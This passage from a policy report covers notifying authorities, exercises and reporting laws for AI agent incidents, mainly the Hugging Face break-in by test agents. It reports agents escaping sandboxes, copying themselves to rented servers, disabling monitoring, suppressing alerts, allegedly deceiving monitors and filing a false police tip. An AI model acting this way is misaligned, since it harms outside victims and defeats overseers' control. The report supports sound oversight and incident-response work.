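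| An agent used a stolen password to enter a supplier's database and started a copy of itself on a rented server that nobody can find. | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Incidents with the same total can differ in important ways. The false police tip would score about 3, the same as the open connection, because the model broke an implicit limit and reached an outsider but was no longer running. Yet the police had received false evidence, so the scale needs a separate rule that the developer tells any affected outsider, whatever the total. Legal reporting duties also apply regardless of the score. The equal weights are arbitrary, and a developer should test the scale on past incidents before relying on it.

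### Authority to notify

Someone on duty should be able to call an agency without waiting for board approval. The written policy can authorize the incident lead and a deputy to do this once an event reaches a set severity score. It can also limit the first call to what happened, what is still running, who may be affected and what remains unknown.

Companies often prefer to have the general counsel approve any contact with government. First accounts of an incident are often wrong, and a lawyer may stop a colleague from guessing at causes or admitting fault based on them. But without a deadline, approval can be delayed while the lawyer seeks certainty. OpenAI said its Medicare notice was late because it wanted more facts. One compromise is to give an on-call lawyer an hour to object, after which the incident lead may go ahead.

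The authority to notify an agency doesn't extend to other actions, such as shutting down a model. Someone else may hold that power, so the person who contacts the agency shouldn't promise a shutdown unless they have it too.

### An inbound channel for affected parties

Outsiders may notice an incident before the developer does. According to a TechRadar contributor, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. He estimates the total number of cases at more than 80.

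An agency's reporting channels can fail, as CISA's did. In May 2026 a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. The researcher also tried a CISA platform meant for flaws affecting the wider community, but CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter asked about it. The agency later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined" and that it had to write a response playbook during the incident, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026).

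In July, CISA and four allied agencies published advice on receiving reports of software flaws. They recommend a public policy, contact details in a standard website file called security.txt, and a reporting channel separate from customer support. They say suppliers should ideally acknowledge a report within two or three business days, but that is too slow for an agent that is still running. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems from a Saturday to a Monday, so a reply within two business days could have come after the attack ended. Developers can use the existing programme for ordinary flaws, but they need a phone line staffed at all hours for incidents still in progress.

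A developer's phone line doesn't help affected parties that don't know whose agent they are dealing with, which was Hugging Face's situation. They are more likely to call the government first, and CISA would then need the inbound contacts of every large developer to ask each one whether the activity was theirs. Giving CISA those contacts is a stronger reason to join JCDC than technical help, which non-members can also get.

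### Access to models for outside responders

Developers could avoid blocking forensic requests like Hugging Face's by approving forensic companies, agency staff and large potential victims for less restricted access in advance. They would have to check applicants' identities, limit access to named people and log its use, since the same access would help an attacker posing as a responder.

Responders can run an open-weight model on their own machines without anyone's permission. This also keeps the victim's evidence from the source developer, which helps if the developer and the victim later disagree about what happened. But responders have to pay for the hardware and may get a less capable model. The National Law Review summary of the Key Practices recommends that developers cross-check key facts with models from outside the family that caused the incident, which is another reason not to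 depend on one supplier. Responders would be wise to arrange access to at least two model families, one of them on their own hardware, and to test both with real attack logs, because harmless sample questions wouldn't show whether the safeguards interfere with the analysis.

### Exercises with government

CISA held two tabletop exercises in 2024, one in Reston, Virginia, in June and one in San Francisco in September. Participants talked through their response to invented cyber incidents involving AI-enabled systems. Industry members of the JCDC took part along with federal and international participants, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. They worked on how companies respond to an incident with several stages, what information companies and the government could share, and where their plans needed improvement.

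The main product was a playbook for working together on AI security incidents. CISA tested a draft at the second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. CISA's account describes the aims of the exercises but not how participants performed, so it doesn't show whether the exercises helped anyone respond faster.

None of the published objectives mentions an agent acting against its own developer's limits. A company that took part in 2024 may have practised helping the victim of an attack on AI but not calling the government about its own model. At NIST's May workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Participants asked for exercises on agent failures. NIST, NSA and CISA want drills to cover detection,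 response, recovery and reporting. A useful drill for a control incident would remove the main contact halfway through, block the company's chat system and require a real call to the agency's duty officer.

### Gaps in NIST's guidance

The 2025 revision of NIST's incident-response guide SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), links incident response to all six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Preparation is therefore part of running the organisation, not just a task for the security team. But the guide covers only cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson told the May workshop in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so it fits poorly when an agent makes an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything.

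The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. If responders can't tell how far an incident extends, they may shut down much more than necessary.

NIST published its own report on the workshop, IR 8621, on November 2, 2026. The report collects the views of more than 400 participants, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how often those difficulties occur. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes several problems they raised:

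- Ordinary network monitoring may miss a planted command or a change in a model's behaviour.
- Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services.
- A model can respond differently to similar inputs, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.
- Cloud providers, resellers and other suppliers may hold the records that investigators need.

Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. A developer therefore needs automatic controls as well as contact lists, to limit the damage while its staff phone their contacts.

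NIST's planned revision of SP 800-61 is one response to these gaps. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency also plans to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and set up a community of interest, which could hold its own exercises. The plan has no deadlines. Until the new guidance appears, companies can settle some of these responsibilities in their contracts. Workshop participants called for clauses on incident notification, audit rights and evidence preservation.

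## Deciding what must be reported under United States law

United States law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. In mid-November 2026, a developer had to check state law, the securities rules and its federal contracts. The broadest federal reporting rule was still pending White House approval. These requirements have different purposes, so one event can trigger several of them or none.

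A developer can work through five questions in order:

1. Who was harmed? Most cybersecurity duties fall on the organisation whose systems or data the incident hit, so the source developer and the affected party have to answer separately.
2. What kind of event was it? Different laws apply to a break-in, a ransom payment, a physical injury and an agent that deceives its developer.
3. Who is covered? This can depend on a company's size, its industry, its contracts, a stock-market listing or the computing power used to train a model.
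4. What starts the clock? It may be a reasonable belief that something happened, its discovery, or a decision that it matters to investors.
5. Who receives the report? Telling one agency seldom satisfies a duty to tell another.

Sometimes the first answer is enough to identify who must act. If an AI agent breaks into a federal civilian agency, that agency must report the break-in to CISA, regardless of what the developer does. If personal information leaks, state breach-notification laws usually require the organisation that held it to tell the people whose information it was.

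### The pending rule for critical infrastructure

CIRCIA would bring CISA more reports than any other law on this list, but it does not bind anyone yet. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the details to a CISA rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, just after missing another target. The rule was still under review on November 11, MeriTalk reported. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026), so this one could last until December 30. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

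Companies have only the 2024 proposal to plan from, and the final rule may be narrower. Critics objected that the proposal covered too many companies and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to the legal alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In a May 26 notice, CISA (2026) invited more input on "refining the scope and burden" of the rule.

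The proposal would cover any organisation that operates in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, healthcare or information technology, and exceeds the government's size limit for a small business of its type. It would also cover organisations of any size that meet a sector-specific test, as hospitals and some defence contractors do. CISA estimated that about 316,000 entities would qualify, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The largest AI developers probably would, because they are large and information technology is one of the sectors. But CISA relied on older descriptions of the sectors, many from 2015, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Those descriptions were not written with today's AI developers in mind.

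A covered organisation would report an incident only if it "actually jeopardizes" an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. The general federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes imminent dangers, but this one does not, so a near-miss would not count. The incident must also be "substantial", which means that it led to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
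- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of operations;
- a significant disruption of the organisation's business;
- a significant compromise through a third party, such as a cloud provider or software supplier.

The organisation would have to report such an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. It would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, even if the attack was too minor to report. It would also have to send CISA any substantial new information promptly until it had fully resolved the incident, and keep its records for two years. CISA could enforce these duties with subpoenas and, ultimately, through the courts. A report to another federal agency would count only if CISA had an agreement with that agency to share substantially similar information.

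### Who would have reported the Hugging Face attack

Under the proposal, the duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences the incident. In July 2026 that was mainly Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This clearly jeopardised a system, but the loss may not have been substantial, because Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The company's size could also have exempted it, unless it met one of the sector-based tests.

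Hugging Face would not have needed to know who had attacked it, because the reporting deadline depends only on when the victim believes an incident has occurred. If Hugging Face had believed this on July 13, the last day of the attack, its report would have been due on July 16. OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source until four days after that. Hugging Face would then have had to send CISA this information in a supplemental report, so CISA could have learned of OpenAI's role from the victim. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16, but that would not have satisfied a duty to tell CISA unless an agreement between the agencies covered it.

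The harm to Hugging Face would not have required OpenAI to report. The agents had also taken over one of OpenAI's internal services, and the proposal's wording does not settle whether that would have required a report. The argument for reporting is that nobody had authorised the agents to take control. The argument against is that OpenAI was running the agents itself, in a test it had ordered, and that trouble with one research service is not a substantial loss.

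Under the third-party test, other affected parties might also have had to report, such as a company whose private data was in one of the five datasets or the owners of the 15 systems that installed the malicious PyPI package. Several victims could therefore have had to send CISA reports about the same agent while its developer did not have to.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts the duty to report on developers instead of victims. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined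 revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The act does not say that this notice replaces the report to Cal OES, so a cautious developer would still file that report.

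A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a frontier model will help cause the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage above $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

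The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies them to the Hugging Face attack.

| Critical safety incident | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No. There is no known theft of frontier weights and no known injury. |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably not. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the known harm is nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
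| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI lost control, but there is no known injury. |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Possibly. |

The deception test is the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure the models' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so this exclusion probably would not apply.

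It is harder to say whether the agents used deception. Getting round a network barrier is not necessarily deceptive, and evidence that the agents hid their actions from OpenAI would make a stronger case. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a greater risk of a disaster on the statutory scale. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company might demonstrate that, though OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test.

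A later discovery may fit the deception test better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. The incident directly involves monitoring and does not seem to have been part of an evaluation, but OpenAI would still have to judge how much it increased catastrophic risk.

If the July attack qualified, the deadline would depend on the date of discovery. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on July 20, so the report would be due on August 4. If the relevant incident was the agents' takeover of the internal service, which responders found on July 5, the report would have been due on July 20. The act does not specify whether a developer discovers an incident when it learns the facts or when it realises that they meet the definition.

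The 24-hour duty applies only if the event is a critical safety incident as well as an imminent danger. Suppose an agent escapes and starts interfering with a hospital's systems, but has not hurt anyone yet. SB 53 would require the developer to report this within 24 hours only if the agent had also met the deception test.

Large developers must also send Cal OES, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES may learn of some problems from these summaries. An assessment might cover agents that get around human oversight, but the act does not require the summary to list individual incidents.

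### What developers have filed in California

Outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI or any other developer has reported a critical safety incident. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a lack of public reports doesn't mean that developers have filed none. Cal OES must produce an annual summary without names, and the first is due on January 1, 2027. The state's listing for the summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives that due date but shows no report so far.

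California Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 16 lawsuit against OpenAI does not settle the question either. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but no separate claim that OpenAI failed to report under SB 53. The state may doubt that the attack met the act's definition, may already have received a report, or may prefer broader claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged violations.

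Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, Xinhua reported. The office had subpoenaed the company on September 30. It still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singled it out over a problem common to all the major laboratories. An incident that involved no injury, catastrophic harm or deception would fall outside SB 53, so even if the figure of 80 is right, it is not a count of missed reports.

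OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the act. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. The act's current definition of a critical safety incident lists no equivalent conduct. A requirement to monitor for such conduct would not by itself require anyone to report it.

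### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act built on California's law, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) reports that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. Her office also announced an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

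Lawmakers then amended the act, so a developer should confirm these terms in the amended text, especially which events count and what starts the reporting period. New York's law was not in force during the Hugging Face attack. If it had been, and if its definition of an incident matches California's, whether the attack had to be reported would again depend on deception, but a developer that made its determination on July 20 would have had until July 23 to report instead of August 4.

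In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which according to KTVU was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An audit can take place when nothing has gone wrong, so it doesn't replace an incident report. Any reporting thresholds, deadlines, recipients and penalties in SB 315 may differ from California's, so a developer should check the text of the law.

### Federal preemption

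Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. By the end of 2025, Congress had rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed another attempt in that year's defence bill. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on November 18, 2026, California was still recommending new AI legislation to close what it called a federal oversight "gap". This suggests that no federal statute had preempted the state reporting duties by then, but developers should check again when an incident happens.

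SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. It also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet it would violate California law. CIRCIA would be an awkward choice because it concerns damage to an organisation's own systems and does not cover most events on California's list.

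### Securities disclosure

Companies with shares listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, rather than discovering it, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

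Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares in July 2026, so neither had to file under Item 1.05. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has listed shares, but Item 1.05 concerns incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them. It would not cover Gemini's entry into three other companies' systems, although any of those companies might have had to file if it was listed. Alphabet would have to consider other securities rules if lawsuits or costs from the breaches became important to investors.

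An 8-K is public, unlike a report to Cal OES. A publicly traded victim may therefore have to announce an incident while the source developer is still investigating. The SEC allows a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

### Incident clauses in federal contracts

A developer that sells to the government may have reporting duties under its contracts. One contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defence contractors to report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. It also requires them to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government information that is not classified. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 72,000 contractors and subcontractors report under the clause.

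A pending rule would create a similar duty for contractors at most other federal agencies, giving them 72 hours from discovery to report unauthorised access to CUI (Starks, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, October 7, 2026). An earlier draft allowed only eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. The Aerospace Industries Association still considers 72 hours too short and asked for 30 days. Lawyers told Starks that the rule could arrive by the end of 2026 but might take until the end of President Trump's term. The US Chamber of Commerce noted that reports would apparently go to contacts at individual agencies rather than a central office, so a company with several government customers might have to report the same incident several times.

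The government has planned a separate contracting rule on reporting incidents and sharing information about cyber threats. It proposed the rule in 2023 and expected to finish it in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

These clauses can apply to much smaller incidents than SB 53 does, since the pending CUI rule would require a report of unauthorised access even if nobody was hurt. The developer would report as a contractor if the agent entered a part of the developer's own network that held CUI, but if the agent read CUI on another contractor's network, that contractor would report. These clauses would cover the Hugging Face attack only if the agents had reached government information, and there is no public sign that they did.

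### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Under White House review on November 11, 2026 |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Ransom payment by a covered organisation | 24 hours from payment | CISA | As above |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES | In force since January 1, 2026 |
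| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk | Appropriate authority, such as the police | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident as defined in the amended act | 72 hours from determination, as announced in December 2025 | New York State | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | See the act | See the act | See the act | Passed in 2026 |
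| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days from the decision that it is material | SEC and the public | In force |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Cyber incident at a defence contractor | 72 hours from discovery | Department of War | In force |
| CUI contract rule, as proposed | Unauthorised access to CUI | 72 hours from discovery | Contact at the relevant agency | Pending on October 7, 2026 |

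Even if both pending federal rules took effect as proposed, some events would trigger none of these duties, unless New York or Illinois defines incidents more broadly than California does:

- a near-miss, such as an unused internet connection in a "sealed" test environment;
- a control incident inside a laboratory that causes no substantial damage and does not meet California's deception test;
- a break-in by an agent at a small private company outside CIRCIA's scope, if it injures nobody, exposes no government information and does not meet the deception test;
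- a harmful act that endangers no computer system and injures nobody, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

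## Reporting duties in the EU, the UK and Australia

Like California, the European Union requires AI developers to report some of the harm their own models cause. In July 2025, only China and the EU had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The UK and Australia have relied on cybersecurity and privacy laws, which mostly require the victim to report. A developer whose agent breaks into a company in the UK or Australia may therefore have to report the incident to the EU but not to the country where it happened.

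### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities.

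The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine breaches until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the news report *KI-Angriffe*.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

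- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "or indirectly" widen the definition to include incidents where the AI isn't the immediate cause. But the definition excludes near-misses, and a power cut that engineers reverse within an hour might not qualify, because the disruption has to be irreversible.

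The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents under Article 73, which covers providers of high-risk AI systems. The draft expressly excludes the separate duty for general-purpose models, so developers of those models can use it only as a hint of how the Commission reads the definition the two duties share.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The act doesn't define "undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it. They depend on the type of harm, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

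| What the model led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so a report would have been due on July 25 under the five-day rule, ten days earlier than under California's law.

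After the first report, the developer must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must also look for incidents in sources beyond their own logs, such as media reports and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report them. The Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

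Soares reported that by July 30, 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which Soares calls X, had signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains the reporting rules. Meta had not signed. It must still report serious incidents if it provides a model with systemic risk, but without agreed deadlines it would have to argue about what "undue delay" means.

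### Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) point out that the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to that article in support of the narrower reading of the reporting duty.

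The result could depend on whether the five customer datasets the agents accessed contained personal information. If they did, the third test might apply, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. A signatory to the code has a weaker argument against reporting, since the code explicitly names cyberattacks.

A second dispute concerns whether the act covers tests at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the act, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

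The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes. The act defines such tests as deliberate trials that gather data on a system used for its intended purpose, so an agent's accidental escape onto the live internet fits the definition badly, even though it happens in the real world. The Commission has a better argument in recital 115 of the act, which calls for a report if the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Until a court decides, a developer that doesn't report an incident because its model was still in testing is taking a considerable risk.

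### Filings and requests in 2026

Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public. OpenAI then filed its report on Hugging Face. A Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 18) that OpenAI had filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry its agents used in May. Independent researchers had accused the agents of trying to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the accusation.

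News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported an incident on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, to the Commission. Between May 11 and July 2, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the wiki as a message board, making 14,666 edits, according to researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). On September 7, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. ABC Color and Benin Web TV took this to be about the wiki, but Euractiv says that OpenAI never reported the wiki incident. Regnier doesn't specify in his quoted remarks which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the Hugging Face incident.

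Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious case. That reading of the act would be defensible, since nobody has shown that the wiki or RubyGems incidents led to any of the four results.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Companies can be fined for sending incorrect or misleading information.

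Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, *KI-Angriffe* reported. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) summarised a Euronews report that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntarily provided documents insufficient, but could not verify the report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 24 the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

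In early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, while unnamed sources told Bloomberg that it planned to open proceedings that month or in January (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Fischer and Presta overstated the formal position when they wrote on November 30 that the AI Office had opened an investigation. Even a voluntary report can therefore lead to compulsory questions, and in serious cases the Commission can restrict a model.

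### Reports to national cyber authorities under NIS2

The EU's second reporting route is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. It generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must report it to its national cyber response team or another authority its country has designated. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

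NIS2 requires reports in three steps:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. It must indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. A notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of severity and impact.
3. A final report within a month of the notification. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

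Each member state had to write these rules into its own law by October 17, 2024, and several were late, so an organisation has to check the national version. The directive doesn't list AI developers, but it does list cloud and data centre providers. A developer that also sells cloud computing might therefore have to report damage to its own service.

Suppose an agent under test in California breaks into a Dutch cloud company, which notices at 9am on a Monday. The company must send the Dutch authorities an early warning by 9am on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9am on Thursday. If personal data leaked, it must also tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. On Wednesday the developer finds the company's files in its agent's records. If the developer has signed the code, it must report to the AI Office by the following Monday.

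From the reports on the same break-in, the Dutch authorities would learn which machines were compromised, and the AI Office which model was responsible. As in the Hugging Face case, the victim's first report would probably lead the authorities to look for an unknown attacker.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general duty to report AI incidents. A developer may still have to report one under two older sets of rules if its own services or data are affected. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, operators of essential services and larger cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces must tell their regulator within 72 hours about incidents that significantly disrupt their services. Data protection law requires organisations to report a breach of personal data within the same period, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Neither law requires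 a developer to report that its agent has broken into somebody else's systems.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend UK reporting duties to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and certain critical suppliers. They would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours, to both their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The bill would also require organisations to report incidents that could have had a significant impact but didn't. Data centres and IT providers would also have to tell affected customers.

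The government introduced the bill on November 12, 2025, and the House of Commons gave it a second reading on January 6, 2026. Companies need to check whether it has since become law and which duties ministers have brought into force. As introduced, it would cover an AI developer that runs a large enough data centre in Britain, but it would not create a duty to report an agent's effects on outsiders.

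Any other report a developer makes to the British government is voluntary. The NCSC accepts reports of cyber incidents from any organisation and can help with serious ones. It has agreed with the data protection regulator not to pass on what a company tells it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent. The AI Security Institute, a research body, tests models that developers choose to give it. It could probably understand a control incident better than the NCSC could, but it has no power to demand a report.

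### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires whoever is responsible for an important asset, such as a hospital, a power grid or a data storage service, to report incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The operator must report an incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it if it has a significant impact on the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if it affects the asset in another way or is likely to. Since May 30, 2025, many businesses must also report a ransom payment within 72 hours.

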